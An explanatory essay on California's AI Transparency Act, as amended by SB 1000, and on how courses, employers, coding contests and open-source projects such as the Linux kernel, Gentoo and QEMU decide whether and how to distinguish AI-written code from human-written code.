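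California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and SB 1000 amended it substantially on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that providers must embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. These must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and must be extremely hard to remove. SB 1000 extended the law to smaller providers by dropping a threshold of one million monthly users. Companies whose systems generate text count as providers, as TechInformed pointed out before the amendment, but the disclosure duties still don't apply to text or code.

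### What different institutions need to know

The law doesn't require labels on code, so each institution has to make its own rules. It should decide what to ask for based on what it wants to learn.

| Setting | What the institution needs to know | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Programming course | The student's own skill | Supervised exam, questions about submitted code |
| Hiring test | The applicant's skill under the conditions of the job | Live exercise with the tools the job allows |
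| Coding contest | Who or what produced the solution | Controlled room and computers |
| Open-source project | Whether the code is good and who answers for it | Review, tests, a named person who takes responsibility |

Some programming teachers ban AI, some allow it if students disclose it, and some require it in later courses. A ban on homework is hard to enforce, since a detector's flag is weak evidence that a particular student used AI. Teachers can avoid relying on detectors by treating homework as practice and basing most of the grade on supervised work. But an exam can't easily test whether a student can plan and maintain a large program. A course can test that with a project that allows AI, followed by questions about the student's decisions.

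Employers, unlike teachers of beginners, can choose whether to allow AI in a test. If programmers at the company use AI all day, a test without it measures a skill they rarely need on its own. In 2025, the design-software company Canva told applicants for technical jobs that it expected them to use AI in interviews. Google said that year that it would bring back at least one in-person round to check the fundamentals. Both approaches make sense. Someone who can't program without AI may also be bad at noticing its mistakes, and noticing them is a large part of the job when agents write the code. An employer could check for that skill with a short supervised exercise without AI, and test everything else with a longer one that allows it.

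Authorship matters most in contests, because a contest among humans is meaningless if an AI may have written the winning program. Organisers of major finals can control the room, the computers and the internet connection, but online contests rely much more on trust. In September 2024, Codeforces, a large contest site, banned contestants from using AI to solve problems but still let them use it to translate the problem statements. Now that AI outperforms the best contestants, an exceptionally good result from an unknown online contestant attracts suspicion, and some of those suspected will be talented beginners who did not use AI.

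Open-source projects mostly need to know whether a change is good and whether somebody will take responsibility for it. Many require contributors to sign off on their code by adding a line with their name, which certifies that they have the right to submit it. Under the Linux kernel's guidance, only a human may add that line, and contributors should name any AI tool in a separate one. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-written contributions in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. The emulator project QEMU adopted a similar rule in 2025, mainly because it was unclear how contributors could certify the origin of AI code.

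Bans on AI-written code depend on contributors' honesty, since a maintainer usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short patch. They can still reduce the number of careless submissions, and they give maintainers a reason to close a request without a long argument. A rule that contributors must be able to explain their changes would have some of the same benefits, and maintainers can check whether contributors meet it.

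### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

Many people would stop distinguishing between human and AI code. A bug in a hospital's software is just as dangerous whoever wrote it, and a reviewer who checks a patch less carefully because a person wrote it is making a mistake. The two are also increasingly hard to separate. If an agent writes a function, a programmer rewrites half of it and another agent fixes the result, neither "human" nor "AI" describes the finished code well.

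Labels can also put people who honestly disclose their use of AI at a disadvantage. People rated poems lower when they believed AI had written them, and Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, says there is evidence that audiences give much less attention to media they know AI has made. If maintainers also discount labelled patches, contributors will learn to remove the label. The project would then have less information than if it had judged every patch by the same standard.

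Knowing who wrote code is useful for more than judging a single piece of it. Suppose researchers discover that a certain model often writes login pages with the same security hole. A company that recorded which model wrote which files can check those files the same day instead of searching everything, much as a carmaker uses serial numbers to recall cars with a bad part. Such records are useful even when AI code is better than human code on average, because copies of one model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of projects.

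Copyright disputes are another reason to keep records, because a log made at the time is far more persuasive evidence of what a company's employees wrote than their memories five years later. AI developers also want to know which text and code came from models, because synthetic data is often worse for training, according to Kirchenbauer and colleagues. And without records, a society can't find out how much of its software depends on a few AI companies.

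These reasons support keeping records of AI use where the people involved have an incentive to keep them accurate. They don't require a maintainer to guess who wrote a patch, and they are compatible with judging all code by the same standard. Courses, contests and some hiring tests are different because the work matters mainly as evidence about a person. If AI can produce the same work, a finished program no longer provides that evidence, and a label from the person being tested can't replace it.
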